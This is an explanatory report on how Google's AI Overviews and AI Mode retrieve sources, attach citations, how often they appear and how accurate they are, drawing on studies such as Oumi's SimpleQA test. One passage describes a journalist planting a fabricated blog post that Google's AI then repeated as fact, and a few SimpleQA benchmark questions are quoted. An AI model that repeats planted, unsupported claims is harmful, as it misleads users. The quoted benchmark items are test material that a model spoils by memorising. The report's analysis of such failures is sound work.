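# Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode: accuracy, citations and how people use them

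## How AI Overviews and AI Mode produce an answer

AI Overviews and AI Mode are Google Search features that answer queries in prose. Each answer comes from a large language model, a program that generates text using patterns it learned from a very large amount of existing text. Google adds links to web pages that should support the answer. An AI Overview appears automatically on the ordinary results page, usually at the top. AI Mode is a separate conversational page where the model writes the whole response and people can ask follow-up questions.

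Few uses of generative AI reach as many people as AI Overviews. Google reported more than a billion users in March 2025, in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). By July 2025 its figure was over 2 billion, which Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) still cite in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, adding that the number has grown since. Most of these people "used" Overviews only by typing something into a search box. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, classes them as a core feature of Search that cannot be turned off, though people can select a "Web" filter after searching to see only text links. Xu and colleagues point out that many readers may not realise that a machine wrote what they are reading.

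Below the Overview are the ranked results, an ordered list of links, each with a title and a line or two from the page. The reader decides which to open and which to trust. Google was also answering questions directly on the results page long before it used a language model to do so. The older feature is the featured snippet, a box that quotes a passage from one page and links to it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) classes featured snippets among "extracted results". The words in a snippet come from a web page, so if they are wrong, either the page was wrong or Google picked a bad passage. The model that writes an AI Overview may combine material from several pages into sentences that appear on none of them, and it can introduce a mistake even when every one of those pages is right.

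AI Mode departs further from the traditional list of links than AI Overviews do. According to the trade publication PPC Land, it has its own tab next to Images, Videos and Shopping. Google built it for long questions that would otherwise take four or five searches. It accepts typing, speech and pictures, and it keeps the context of earlier questions. In Google's example, someone who has asked for a comparison of cats and dogs can then ask "Which one lives longer?" without naming the animals again. In the March 2025 document, Google also warned that the same query will probably get a different response, with different links, in AI Mode than in an Overview, because AI Mode used more advanced models. A finding about one feature therefore cannot be assumed to apply to the other.

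### From a question to an answer

Google has described the process in several documents, mostly for people who run websites. The most detailed is *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which Schwartz (2026) quoted at length in November 2026 in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode*. It is the company's own account, and nobody outside Google can watch the system run. But it is specific enough to trace how the system handles a question, such as "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", an example from Google's current guide for website owners.

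Google's systems have to decide whether to show an Overview for the lawn question. According to the March 2025 document, an Overview should add something beyond what the results page already gives, and Google should have high confidence in the quality of the answer. The lawn question is a strong candidate because it has many possible remedies, scattered over many pages. Google tries to keep Overviews away from explicit, dangerous or highly sensitive topics, may leave them off breaking news, and limits them where the web has little good material on a subject, which it calls a "data void". It sets a higher standard for sources on queries about health or money. AI Mode answers far more queries, though its trial version showed a list of links instead when confidence was low.

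All of this is documented only in outline. Google does not publish the thresholds or the list of topics, as Xu and colleagues complain, so outsiders have to measure how often an Overview appears. It is also unclear when Google's software decides whether to show one. A confidence test could assess the query alone, before the model has written anything, or it could assess a finished answer. Xu and colleagues found seven results pages with a hidden message saying no AI Overview was available for the search. This suggests that the software prepared a slot and then left it empty, but seven pages out of tens of thousands are weak evidence.

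If the lawn question passes, the Overview starts from the ranked results for the query as typed. Google's systems check that these results are relevant and give snippets from them to the model as the basis for its text. In this method, generally called retrieval-augmented generation or grounding, the model writes from pages the search engine has just fetched instead of relying only on what it learned in training. For the lawn question, the snippets might come from a university's gardening pages and a forum thread about dandelions.

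Google does not specify how much of each retrieved page the model receives. The word "snippets" suggests short passages, but Google's guide for website owners says its systems review "the specific information" from the pages, which could mean anything from a sentence to the entire text. If the model receives only passages, they may leave out a warning that appears three paragraphs further down the page.

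The model may then run searches of its own. In this process, which Google calls query fan-out, the model generates several related queries, the search engine runs them at the same time, and the results go into one pool. For the weedy lawn, Google gives three example queries, about the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and preventing weeds. Search Engine Journal reported that Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, described the same mechanism for both features on the podcast *Search Off the Record*. Google's November 2026 wording for Overviews is that the model "may" run related searches, whereas Google presents fan-out as the normal way AI Mode works. In AI Mode, fan-out also extends beyond web pages to shopping data and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things.

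Danny Sullivan of Google gave fan-out as part of the reason why the links in Overviews differ from the usual results, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Central Live NYC*. A page about weeding without chemicals may rank very well for that narrower query but nowhere near the top for the question the gardener typed. Google can still add the page to the pool and link to it.

A version of Gemini (Google's family of language models) adapted for Search then writes the answer from the pool of retrieved material. It might combine mowing height from one page with herbicide timing from another in a single paragraph that neither page contains. Google has trained the AI Mode model specifically for this task. In the March 2025 document, Google describes using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for behaviour its developers want, to favour statements that are more likely to be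 accurate and that the retrieved material supports.

In the same document, Google claims that Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" (confidently make things up) as other language models might. It is more cautious about AI Mode, which it says may in rare cases state something false with confidence, and may also misread a web page or miss its context. Google also says that differently phrased questions, such as "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?", can produce different answers.

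Google keeps changing the Gemini model that writes the answers. AI Mode began on a custom version of Gemini 2.0 in March 2025, and two months later both features were moving to Gemini 2.5, according to Aleyda Solis' *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique*. In November 2026 Google gave Pro subscribers access in AI Mode to a model called Gemini 4 Carbon, previously available only on the more expensive Ultra plan. At about the same time it stopped showing the model's name at the top of the page, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*. Two people who ask AI Mode the same question on the same afternoon may therefore get answers from different models, with no label showing which model each of them got. An error rate from early 2025 applies to a model several versions old.

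### Whether the links come before the text or after it

The last step is to attach links. Google says the model composes the response from the web results it found, "and then cites and links to the pages that support the information", a step it calls corroboration. By this description, the page linked at the end of a sentence is not necessarily the one the sentence came from, although readers will naturally assume it is.

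In the documented process, the search engine fetches pages before the model starts to write, and pages are matched to individual statements after the text is written. The order is slightly less clear for AI Mode, because Google wrote in March 2025 that its models identify further supporting pages while generating the response. Some of the linked pages may therefore have been added after part of the answer was written.

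If that is right, a link shows that Google's system matched a page to a statement, not that the statement came from the page. This may not matter to the gardener, since a page that confirms the advice is useful either way. But it matters to anyone trying to explain mistakes, because a sentence can accurately summarize one page and link to another that only partly agrees with it. Google does not say whether the model that writes the text also does the matching, or what happens to a sentence that has no good match. The November document does mention checks before a response is displayed.

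Outsiders have tried to infer the missing details. Search Engine Journal took Todorovic's remarks to mean that the AI features run "an entirely separate retrieval layer" on top of normal ranking. Xu and colleagues found that many sites cited in Overviews are missing from the first page of results for the same query, and concluded that Google selects sources by a mechanism distinct from its ranking algorithm. Google says the features are "integrated directly" with its core ranking and quality systems. If the ordinary ranking system handles each fan-out query, the pool will contain many pages that would not have reached the first page for the typed query, even without a second ranking algorithm. The finding therefore fits both accounts, and the documentation is not detailed enough to decide between them.

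Another approach is to study related Google products. The search-marketing agency Resoneo (2026) studied Web Guide, an experimental page that groups links by theme and, unusually, shows its retrieval steps. Resoneo repeats a report that Web Guide uses a lightweight retrieval system that became public during the US government's antitrust case against Google. AI Overviews may well use a similar system, since both products have to run many searches quickly, but this is a guess by analogy.

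### Correct, supported and complete

The system writes an answer from web pages and then matches its text against pages, so the answer can be good or bad in several separate ways. People often use the word "accurate" without distinguishing between them.

Suppose the Overview for the lawn question says, "Spread a pre-emergent herbicide in early spring to stop crabgrass." A pre-emergent herbicide keeps seeds from sprouting. The answer is *correct*, meaning it agrees with a reference answer known to be true, whatever the linked page contains. It is also *supported* if the linked page states or implies the same thing. If the link leads to an article about mowing height, the answer is still correct but unsupported, and a gardener can't use the link to check it.

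The Overview might say, "Pour boiling water on the weeds; it will not harm the grass," and link to a forum post that makes the same claim. The post supports the answer, so a test that only compared the two would pass it. But the answer is false, because boiling water kills grass as readily as it kills dandelions.

An answer is *complete* if it contains what an expert says a good answer must contain. The herbicide answer is correct, but it would be incomplete even with a link to a page that fully supports it, because it omits a warning an expert would include. The product that stops crabgrass seed from sprouting also stops grass seed, so a gardener who spreads it and reseeds bare patches in the same week will still have bare patches in June.

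The credibility of a source is a separate question from the accuracy of the answer, since the system can misinterpret a university's page or draw correct information from an amateur's forum post.

As Google describes it, the corroboration step checks whether web pages support an answer. It can't check independently whether what the pages say is true. Google relies on its ranking systems to find good pages, and when they bring in bad ones, the result is likely to be a false answer that the pages support.

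### How the links appear on the page

Google links to only some of the pages that support an answer. It balances relevance and quality against a clear layout and a varied set of sources when choosing which links to show and how to show them. A page that supports a sentence may therefore be hidden behind a button because other links already fill the space.

Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center collected results pages in April 2025. They found that on a desktop computer, an AI Overview highlighted up to three sources in a column to the right of the text, with a "Show all" button for the rest. On a phone, no sources might be visible until the reader tapped "Show more", so someone who read only the first lines could have seen none.

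In May 2026 Google began placing links within the text, directly beside the words they relate to. In a plan for a long bicycle trip, a link to a Pacific coast touring guide might appear next to the bullet point about terrain (9to5Google, *Google making links in AI Mode and AI Overviews*). On a desktop, hovering over a link now shows the site's name or the page's title, because Google thinks people hesitate to click when they are unsure where a link leads. In October 2026 Google announced that links in the text would appear higher up more often, and that a "Dive Deeper" section at the end of some responses would get thumbnails (Li, 2026, *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links*). Google also shows cards that group several sources and rows of links that the reader can expand.

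In the old layout, three links in a side column suggested general background reading. The newer layout attaches links to particular sentences, which suggests something stronger, that the linked page supports the sentence. Readers can reasonably hold Google to that.

Google also shows a disclaimer with its answers: "AI responses may include mistakes." The wording is the same for a question about weeds as for one about a drug dose, so readers can't use it to tell which answers deserve more doubt. For some health and money queries, Google also advises users to consult an expert or verify the information.

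### From a trial in 2023 to a merged page in 2026

Google first offered AI-written answers in May 2023, in a trial for volunteers called Search Generative Experience, which it introduced in *An overview of SGE* (2023). In May 2024, it renamed the feature AI Overviews and released it to the American public.

Within days of the release, people were sharing screenshots of Overviews that recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza and a small rock a day as part of a healthy diet. The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit, and the rock advice from an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion. Google stressed in a blog post, *AI Overviews*, that Overviews do not simply generate text from training data and that they rely on its ranking systems. That was true, but this reliance on search results also led to the errors. In both cases the model had repeated what a real page contained, so these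 most famous errors were false answers supported by a source. By March 2025 Google was reporting better detection of satire and limits on Overviews for odd queries that have little serious coverage on the web.

That same month, Google opened AI Mode to paying subscribers who chose to try it, and at its developer conference in May 2025 it launched AI Mode across the United States. Overviews spread from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025, according to a count cited by Xu and colleagues. In June 2026, Google began testing the first dedicated setting that lets websites stay out of these answers while remaining in ordinary search.

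The two features began to overlap during 2026. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews* that the custom layouts and interactive tools Google had introduced in AI Mode began to reach Overviews in August. A larger change came later that month. Until then, an Overview had shown only its first few lines, and the reader had to click "Show more" for the rest. Schwartz (2026) confirmed in *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses* that for some queries the whole answer now opened at once, at about the length of an AI Mode response. The ranked results moved far down the page. Beneath the answer was an existing "Ask anything" box, which takes the reader into AI Mode when they type a question. Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, saw the change only on desktop computers.

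Reports at the time differed on how widely Google would show full-length AI Overviews. *Google is making AI Overviews even bigger on some search queries* (Schoon, 2026) described the change on August 31 as already "widely applied", while Robby Stein of Google told Schwartz that Overviews expand only for topics where the company's systems determine it to be most useful. Stein's description has held up better, since the full-length version did not become the standard for all searches. *Google Testing Replacing Show More Button On AI Overviews With Loading* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the "Show more" button was still there in late September, when Google was testing a "Loading..." label in its place.

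Since November 2026, Google has shown AI Overviews fully expanded by default for definition searches, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default*. When Schwartz searched for "define expandable", the Overview filled the entire visible part of the page, and the first ordinary link was below it.

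## How often a search returns an AI answer

The trigger rate is the share of searches that return an AI Overview. Published estimates run from under 14% to over 96%, and they may all be right. Chapekis and colleagues found Overviews on about 18% of the Google searches that a panel of American adults made in March 2025. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reported about 42% for desktop searches in January and February 2026. Xu and colleagues found 13.7% a few weeks later, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reported 96.4% in September 2026.

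These studies used very different searches. Xu and colleagues used whatever was trending that day, while Agnoli and colleagues used health questions with a median length of 31 words. The share of searches that return an AI Overview therefore depends as much on which searches are chosen as on Google. None of these figures include AI Mode, because a person who opens it has already asked for an AI answer.

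### Searches that people made themselves

The Pew panel and the desktop experiment come closest to everyday use, because both recorded what people typed for their own purposes. The 900 Pew panelists entered 68,879 distinct queries in March. The 18% is the share of their searches that would have returned an Overview in April, when the researchers collected the results pages.

Google objected to the study's "skewed query-set that is not representative of Search traffic", in a statement that MediaPost reported. The panel of 900 Americans doesn't represent searchers worldwide, but the polling firm Ipsos recruited it by postal address to make it as representative of American adults as possible. That is a sounder basis than most estimates of the trigger rate have. Google could settle the matter by publishing the rate. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) calls for search companies to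 publish theirs every quarter, by market and topic.

Agarwal and Sen counted 70,132 searches by 770 people recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. A browser extension hid the Overviews from about half of the participants. Google returned an Overview for 43% of searches in the group that could see them and 41% in the group where the extension hid them. A revised version of the paper puts the rate at about 41%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*.

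It is unclear how much of the rise from 18% to 42% came from changes at Google, because the participants also differed. Aral and colleagues sent Google the same 11,372 queries twice, so any change in their results came from Google. In the United States, 42% of the queries returned an Overview in October and November 2024, and 67% did around the start of September 2025.

Growth varied by type of query. Across the seven countries that already had Overviews in 2024, the rate rose by half for questions, to 74%, and nearly tripled for statements, to 45%. It more than quadrupled, to 15%, for navigational queries, where someone types a site's name to get there. Everyday searches include many statements and site names. Growth like this could therefore have raised the rate in a panel like Pew's most of the way to 42%, even without differences between participants, although the periods overlap only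 in part.

### Lists of test queries

The 67% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use because almost nine in ten of the queries came from three collections, two built for research on answering questions and the third from the question-and-answer site Quora. Agarwal and Sen also say the choice of queries probably explains why their own figure is lower.

How often Google returns an AI Overview depends heavily on the queries tested. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues sent Google 11,500 queries in December 2025 through a service that imitated a phone in Newark, New Jersey. Overall, 65.6% returned an Overview, but the rate was 17.4% for searches that shoppers had typed into Amazon and 94.6% for complex questions from Reddit. Switching to a desktop setting barely changed the overall rate, so the device is unlikely to explain much of the gap between other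 studies.

Grossman and colleagues consider 51.5% their most representative result. It comes from 5,000 queries in ORCAS, a public collection of real searches. Even this may be somewhat higher than the rate in daily use, because a list of queries usually counts each one once, while huge numbers of people type the same few site names every day.

The rate also varies by location. In late 2025, Overviews appeared on 55% to 70% of Aral and colleagues' queries in most countries that had them, but on only 7.4% in Iceland and none in France. Google switched Overviews on in France on July 22, 2026, according to PPC Land. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) found a rate of 81% for its test queries from an American location and 65% from a German one.

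### Trending searches

Xu and colleagues collected queries from Google Trends, a public page that lists searches with high or rising interest. Every 24 hours for 40 days, from March 13 to April 21, 2026, their program exported the American list for each of 19 topics. It then typed each query into Google letter by letter, with random pauses to imitate a person. Each search used a fresh copy of Chrome with no cookies or history, and all of them came from one location in Northern Virginia. The clean profile keeps any one person's history from affecting the results, but it also means that the study cannot show how Google treats users whose history it has.

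Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7%) returned an AI Overview. A query that trended on five days counts five times in that total. The rate rises to 16.0% if each of the 32,608 distinct queries has equal weight.

Sports accounted for 51% of the searches and entertainment for another 15%, so the overall rate mostly reflects those two topics. By topic, the rate ranged from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. Some of these rates come from small samples, and the one for beauty and fashion is based on five Overviews in 142 searches. The rate for health was 26.6% across 278 searches, and chance alone could shift it by five points either way. Health rates also vary widely between studies. The rate was 58% worldwide in 2025 for Aral and colleagues' health queries and 96.4% for Agnoli and colleagues' long questions.

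### Questions, keywords and length

Xu and colleagues found that the rate of Overviews differed more by wording than by topic. Searches that began with one of 15 question words, such as "how" or "is", returned an Overview 64.7% of the time, against 9.5% for all others. The rate was 84.3% for "how", 73.4% for "why" and 47.9% for "who". Longer searches also returned Overviews more often. Among searches that were not questions, the rate was 3.4% for two words and 38.7% for six or more. Single-word searches were an exception, at 9.9%. This may be because many two-word trending searches are a person's first and last name, though Xu and colleagues did not test this.

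Grossman and colleagues came close to directly testing whether wording a search as a question makes an AI Overview more likely. They had a language model cut 1,000 questions down to keywords, so that "when was the first cell phone call made" became "first cell phone call". An Overview appeared for 86.2% of the questions and 76.5% of the keyword versions, so most searches returned one even without the question wording.

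Phrasing a search as a question therefore added only about ten points in that test, compared with the 55-point gap among trending searches. Most of the larger gap probably comes from what people want when they write out a question. However, nearly all of the test queries were strong candidates for an Overview in either form, so wording could matter more in borderline cases.

Grossman and colleagues turned Amazon product searches such as "star lamp projector galaxy" into questions, such as which projector is best for a small room. The share that returned an AI Overview rose from 17.4% to 92%. The rewording changed the request itself, because someone who types the original search wants to find a product, while someone who asks the question wants advice, which an Overview can give.

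### Does Google hold back on politics?

Trending searches about politics returned an Overview only 7.5% of the time, and those about law and government 9.6%. Xu and colleagues interpret the low rates as a sign of "undisclosed editorial discretion", meaning that Google withholds AI answers on some political subjects without publishing its criteria.

Google's published policy doesn't make clear whether it restricts Overviews for political searches. After an Overview suggested putting glue on pizza, Google (2024) wrote that it aimed not to show Overviews for "hard news topics". By March 2025 it had softened this to "may not appear". It also has a rule on "highly sensitive" topics, but it is unclear whether that covers a Senate race. Either rule, where it applies, would reduce how often political searches return an Overview.

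But the low rate for trending political searches might reflect their wording rather than a rule about politics. Most are probably short, such as a name or an event typed by someone who wants the latest news. Across all topics, searches that were not questions had a rate of 9.5%, and by that standard 7.5% is unremarkable. The rate was also low for travel, at 8.7%, and lower still for beauty, where political caution can't be the reason. To show that Google treats politics differently, Xu and colleagues would need the rate for political questions, but they report rates by topic and by wording only separately.

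Grossman and colleagues asked Google what each current member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. An Overview appeared 93.8% of the time. Google also often showed Overviews for debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights, and a third of those Overviews opened with a yes or a no. These results suggest that Google has no blanket rule against Overviews on political topics.

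The same team found that 8.1% of trending searches across all subjects returned an AI answer. The rate was 4.8% for searches that had started trending within the previous five days and 12.7% for older ones. This difference would be consistent with a rule limiting AI answers on breaking news, but Google's confidence in an answer might also grow as more pages cover an event.

News cannot be the whole explanation, because the trigger rate across Xu and colleagues' searches jumped to 32.1% on April 2, 2026, the day the Artemis II moon mission launched. Google may still be more careful with political news than with a rocket launch. Asking what a senator is known for is a much weaker test of that than asking whether the senator lied last week. Xu and colleagues have released their data, so someone could compare political and scientific searches of the same length and form. Until then, the 7.5%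 is weak evidence that Google has a special rule for politics.

There is better evidence that Google restricts other topics. Aral and colleagues' list included 74 queries that mentioned Covid. In 2024, 1% of Covid queries returned an Overview, compared with about half of health queries. In 2025, 66% of Covid queries did. This is hard to explain unless Google lifted a restriction. Aral and colleagues connect the change to Donald Trump's executive order ending federal efforts against online misinformation, which he signed on the first day of his second term. However, their two snapshots were most of a year apart, so they cannot show when the change happened. Google may simply have stopped treating Covid as a fast-moving story.

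*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that Google withholds some answers. In searches for baby care and pregnancy questions in April 2025, the code of some results pages contained an Overview that the reader could not see. Some of these pages carried a banner saying that no Overview was available, and others showed nothing in its place. A program that reads only the code may therefore overstate the trigger rate by counting Overviews that Google never displayed.

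### Choosing a denominator

An estimate of how often people see an Overview in daily life has to be based on the searches people made, counting repeats. The best recent figure of that kind is 41% or 42%, from American desktop users in early 2026, and the rate may well have risen since. A fixed list of queries is better for finding out whether Google has changed when it shows Overviews, because the queries stay the same. Someone with a long question about a symptom can expect an Overview almost every time, whatever the average for all searches.

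The choice of trigger rate also changes any total calculated from it. If one Overview in ten contained a mistake, about four in every hundred searches would return a faulty Overview at the desktop rate, between one and two at the rate for trending searches, and nearly ten at the rate for long health questions. Agarwal and Sen estimate that other websites lose roughly a quarter of a click for each Overview. That is about ten clicks per hundred searches at a trigger rate of 42%, but only four or five at Pew's 18%.

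Multiplying an error rate by the share of searches that return an Overview works only if both numbers describe the same kind of search. The searches that return Overviews are far from a random sample. Questions made up less than 8% of Xu and colleagues' searches but 36% of those that returned an Overview, and more than a third of the Overviews were about sports. Multiplying the error rate for those Overviews by the 96.4% figure for long health questions would therefore not reliably estimate how many patients read a mistake.

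## How often the answers are correct

Testing whether an AI Overview is correct requires a reference answer known to be true. This rules out many ordinary searches, such as which laptop to buy, and favours questions about names, dates and numbers. The most widely reported estimate comes from Oumi, an AI start-up that put questions of this kind to Google at the request of The New York Times, which published the results in April 2026. According to the article, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, 85% of Overviews were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026.

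### The SimpleQA questions

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a standard set of 4,326 short test questions that OpenAI released in 2024. Each has a single answer that should never change. The questions include who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and which American TV station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), paid trainers wrote the questions and linked to a web page supporting each answer. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched.

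The questions also had to be hard for language models. Each trainer looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to discard the question unless at least one was wrong. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, answered only 38% of the final set correctly.

But those models answered from memory, while a search engine can look the answer up. Wikipedia was one of the trainers' sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Google researchers later made a cleaned-up version of the benchmark, and *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports "near perfect performance" on it when models can use tools such as search. So when an Overview gets a SimpleQA question wrong, Google's system probably failed to find the right page or misread it.

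### How Oumi graded the answers

Oumi's program typed each question into Google, expanded the Overview, took a screenshot and converted it to text. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then compared the text with the reference answer (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). It checked only the detail the question asked for, so an Overview that gave the right year for an event but the wrong city was marked correct if the question was about the year.

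Oumi's own model, HallOumi, judged whether the linked pages supported each claim in an answer. It did not grade the answers for accuracy, as some news reports said. In February, more than half of the correct answers included a claim that the linked pages did not fully support.

The 91% is also based on far fewer answers than the press reports suggest. The reports gave the number of searches as 4,326, but Webb's figures for February cover 1,609 Overviews, of which 1,472 were correct. Oumi kept an Overview only if every link in it led to a specific passage that the program could find. It needed those passages to check whether the sources supported the answer, but the rule also removed answers from the correctness figure. This rule and the searches that returned no Overview excluded 63% of the benchmark, and nobody knows whether Google does better or worse on those questions.

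When no Overview appeared, the program waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. Google's software may therefore have withheld some of the 1,609 answers at first, and a person searching only once would not have seen those.

The improvement from 85% to 91% is less certain than either figure. Google made Gemini 3 the default model for Overviews in January 2026, according to its post *The latest AI news we announced in January*. From November until then, Google had used it only for the most difficult questions, as Engadget reported in *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*. A better model should make fewer mistakes, but Oumi had usable Overviews from both rounds for only 158 questions. On those, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, a gain of about eight questions. Google can answer the same query differently seconds later, so a gain that small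 could be partly luck.

### What the errors looked like

For one question, about when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the Overview gave 1987, but the museum opened on May 11, 1986. The Overview linked to a Facebook post that didn't mention the opening date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A person reading those pages might have made the same mistake, but could at least have seen that the Wikipedia page contradicted itself.

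In two other cases, Google's system found the right page but still got the answer wrong. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but answered that there was no record of his induction. Asked about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, the Overview used the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

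The Yo-Yo Ma answer also shows that "incorrect" can cover different kinds of failure. OpenAI's grading scheme has a third category, "not attempted", for responses that neither give the reference answer nor contradict it. Webb reports only correct and incorrect answers, so some of the 9% may be Overviews that failed to answer. Those are less likely to mislead anyone than a wrong date stated as fact.

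### Google's objections

Google said the study had "serious holes". In its fullest statement, which Ortiz quotes in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Google complained that the benchmark is full of errors, that Oumi used one AI to grade another, and that the questions are not what people search for.

OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the benchmark's questions, and Wei and colleagues concluded from the disagreements that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. Some questions were ambiguous or had more than one right answer. An Overview that gives a true answer to a faulty question may count as wrong. If that happened with every faulty question, the real error rate would be about 6% instead of 9%.

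Google's own researchers found more faults. At one stage of their clean-up, Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. This probably overstates the problem in the full benchmark, because they had already favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. Those are more likely to include questions with a wrong reference answer, since a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

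Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the original benchmark are within about three points of their scores on Google's version. That doesn't answer the objection, because after removing faulty questions, Haas and colleagues also removed the easiest ones to keep the test difficult, and they say the two changes roughly cancelled out. Before they removed the easiest questions, repairing the faults and accepting numerical answers that were close had raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. Google is right on this point, and a corrected benchmark would probably raise Overviews' score by a few percentage points.

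The complaint about AI grading is weaker, because comparing an answer with a known name or date is easy for a language model. Wei and colleagues read 300 answers that their automatic grader had marked and disagreed with two of the grades. Overviews are harder to grade because they are longer, and Haas and colleagues found that a grader could be inconsistent when a response added extra information. Oumi's staff checked a small sample of the correctness grades by hand, but Webb doesn't give an error rate for them.

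Grading mistakes would also tend to inflate Google's measured error rate. There are about ten times as many right answers as wrong ones, so a grader that errs equally often on both will mark more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. A 1% grading error rate would add about 0.8 percentage points to the measured error rate. Allowing for both problems, the true error rate on questions like these may be closer to 6% than 9%.

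### Are ordinary searches easier?

Google's remaining objection is that few people search for the kind of facts in the test, such as who won an engineering award in 2010. This objection is the most important and the hardest to check. Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that it was "somewhat valid". The Decoder argues that the failure rate is bound to be higher on questions chosen because a model had failed them.

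Overviews read web pages rather than working from memory, which weakens this argument, because SimpleQA leaves out much of what makes real searches difficult for such a system. Its answers don't change, its sources are supposed to agree, it has no trick questions, and every question had to be answerable by the end of 2023. The Times article in the Miami Herald opens with a search too recent to have been in the benchmark. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The answer in the Overview was that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, and it appeared directly above a Daily Mail headline about his death.

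Google also does badly when the only page on a subject is unreliable. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship that he had made up, with himself in first place. A day later, Google named him the top hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Google dismissed most examples like this as unrealistic searches, and few people will type that one. But a small business or a new supplement may also have only one page about it, written by its owner or seller.

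However, people also ask Google many easy questions, such as the capital of a country or the length of a film. The error rate for ordinary searches could therefore be higher or lower than 9%. Google could measure the rate by grading a random sample of its Overviews, but David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that the company had not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data.

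The Times reported that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's own tests, and called this similar to Oumi's result. But the model was working without search in those tests, so the figure is weak evidence of how accurate Overviews are.

### Millions of wrong answers an hour

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If every search returned an Overview and 9% of Overviews were wrong, Google would give about 51 million wrong answers an hour. TechSpot gave a figure of more than 57 million, which matches an error rate of 10%. But many searches return no Overview, so the estimate must also account for how often one appears. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that 50% of searches return an Overview and estimated 616 million wrong answers a day, or about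 26 million an hour.

The measured trigger rates give a wide range of results:

| Share of searches with an Overview | Searches behind the rate | Wrong answers an hour, if 9% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None (an assumption) | 51 million |
| 51.5% | A public collection of real queries | 26 million |
| 42% | Searches by American desktop users | 22 million |
| 13.7% | Trending searches | 7 million |

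The 51.5% comes from Grossman and colleagues and the 13.7% from Xu and colleagues. The Times reported "tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour, which is consistent with the desktop rate but not with the rate for trending searches.

These figures all assume that the searches returning Overviews are as hard as SimpleQA questions. The desktop rate gives 7 million wrong answers an hour if the searches are easier and only 3% of Overviews are wrong, and 36 million if they are harder and 15% are wrong. The estimate therefore depends about as much on the error rate for ordinary searches as on the trigger rate, and nobody outside Google can measure that error rate well.

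The total number of wrong answers also depends on how often people ask each question. A mistake in the answer to a question that a million people ask today counts a million times, while a mistake about the Goldsboro river might count once. Google probably does better on popular questions because more pages answer them, which would lower the total. Many Overviews also respond to requests with no single right answer, such as what to plant in a shady corner, and it isn't clear what a 9% error rate would mean for those.

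Still, Google probably shows millions of wrong answers an hour. Even if AI Overviews appeared on only 13.7% of searches, their error rate would have to be below about 1.3% for the total to fall under a million.

### AI Mode and the newer models

Oumi did not test AI Mode, and its February results predate another model change. In May 2026, Google announced in *A new era for AI Search* that Gemini 3.5 Flash was becoming the default model in AI Mode, but did not say there which model would write Overviews.

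The most useful test since then comes from Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families. It tested both features between May 19 and July 1, 2026, using accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. On questions with known answers, such as who holds an office or a sports record, AI Mode was correct 90% to 100% of the time and Overviews 85% to 90% (*Google Search*, 2026). On news stories only a few days old, both features were fully accurate about 75% of the time. When they made mistakes, they usually had the general story right but the details wrong. During a disease outbreak, for example, both named the right disease but gave case counts that didn't match the official ones.

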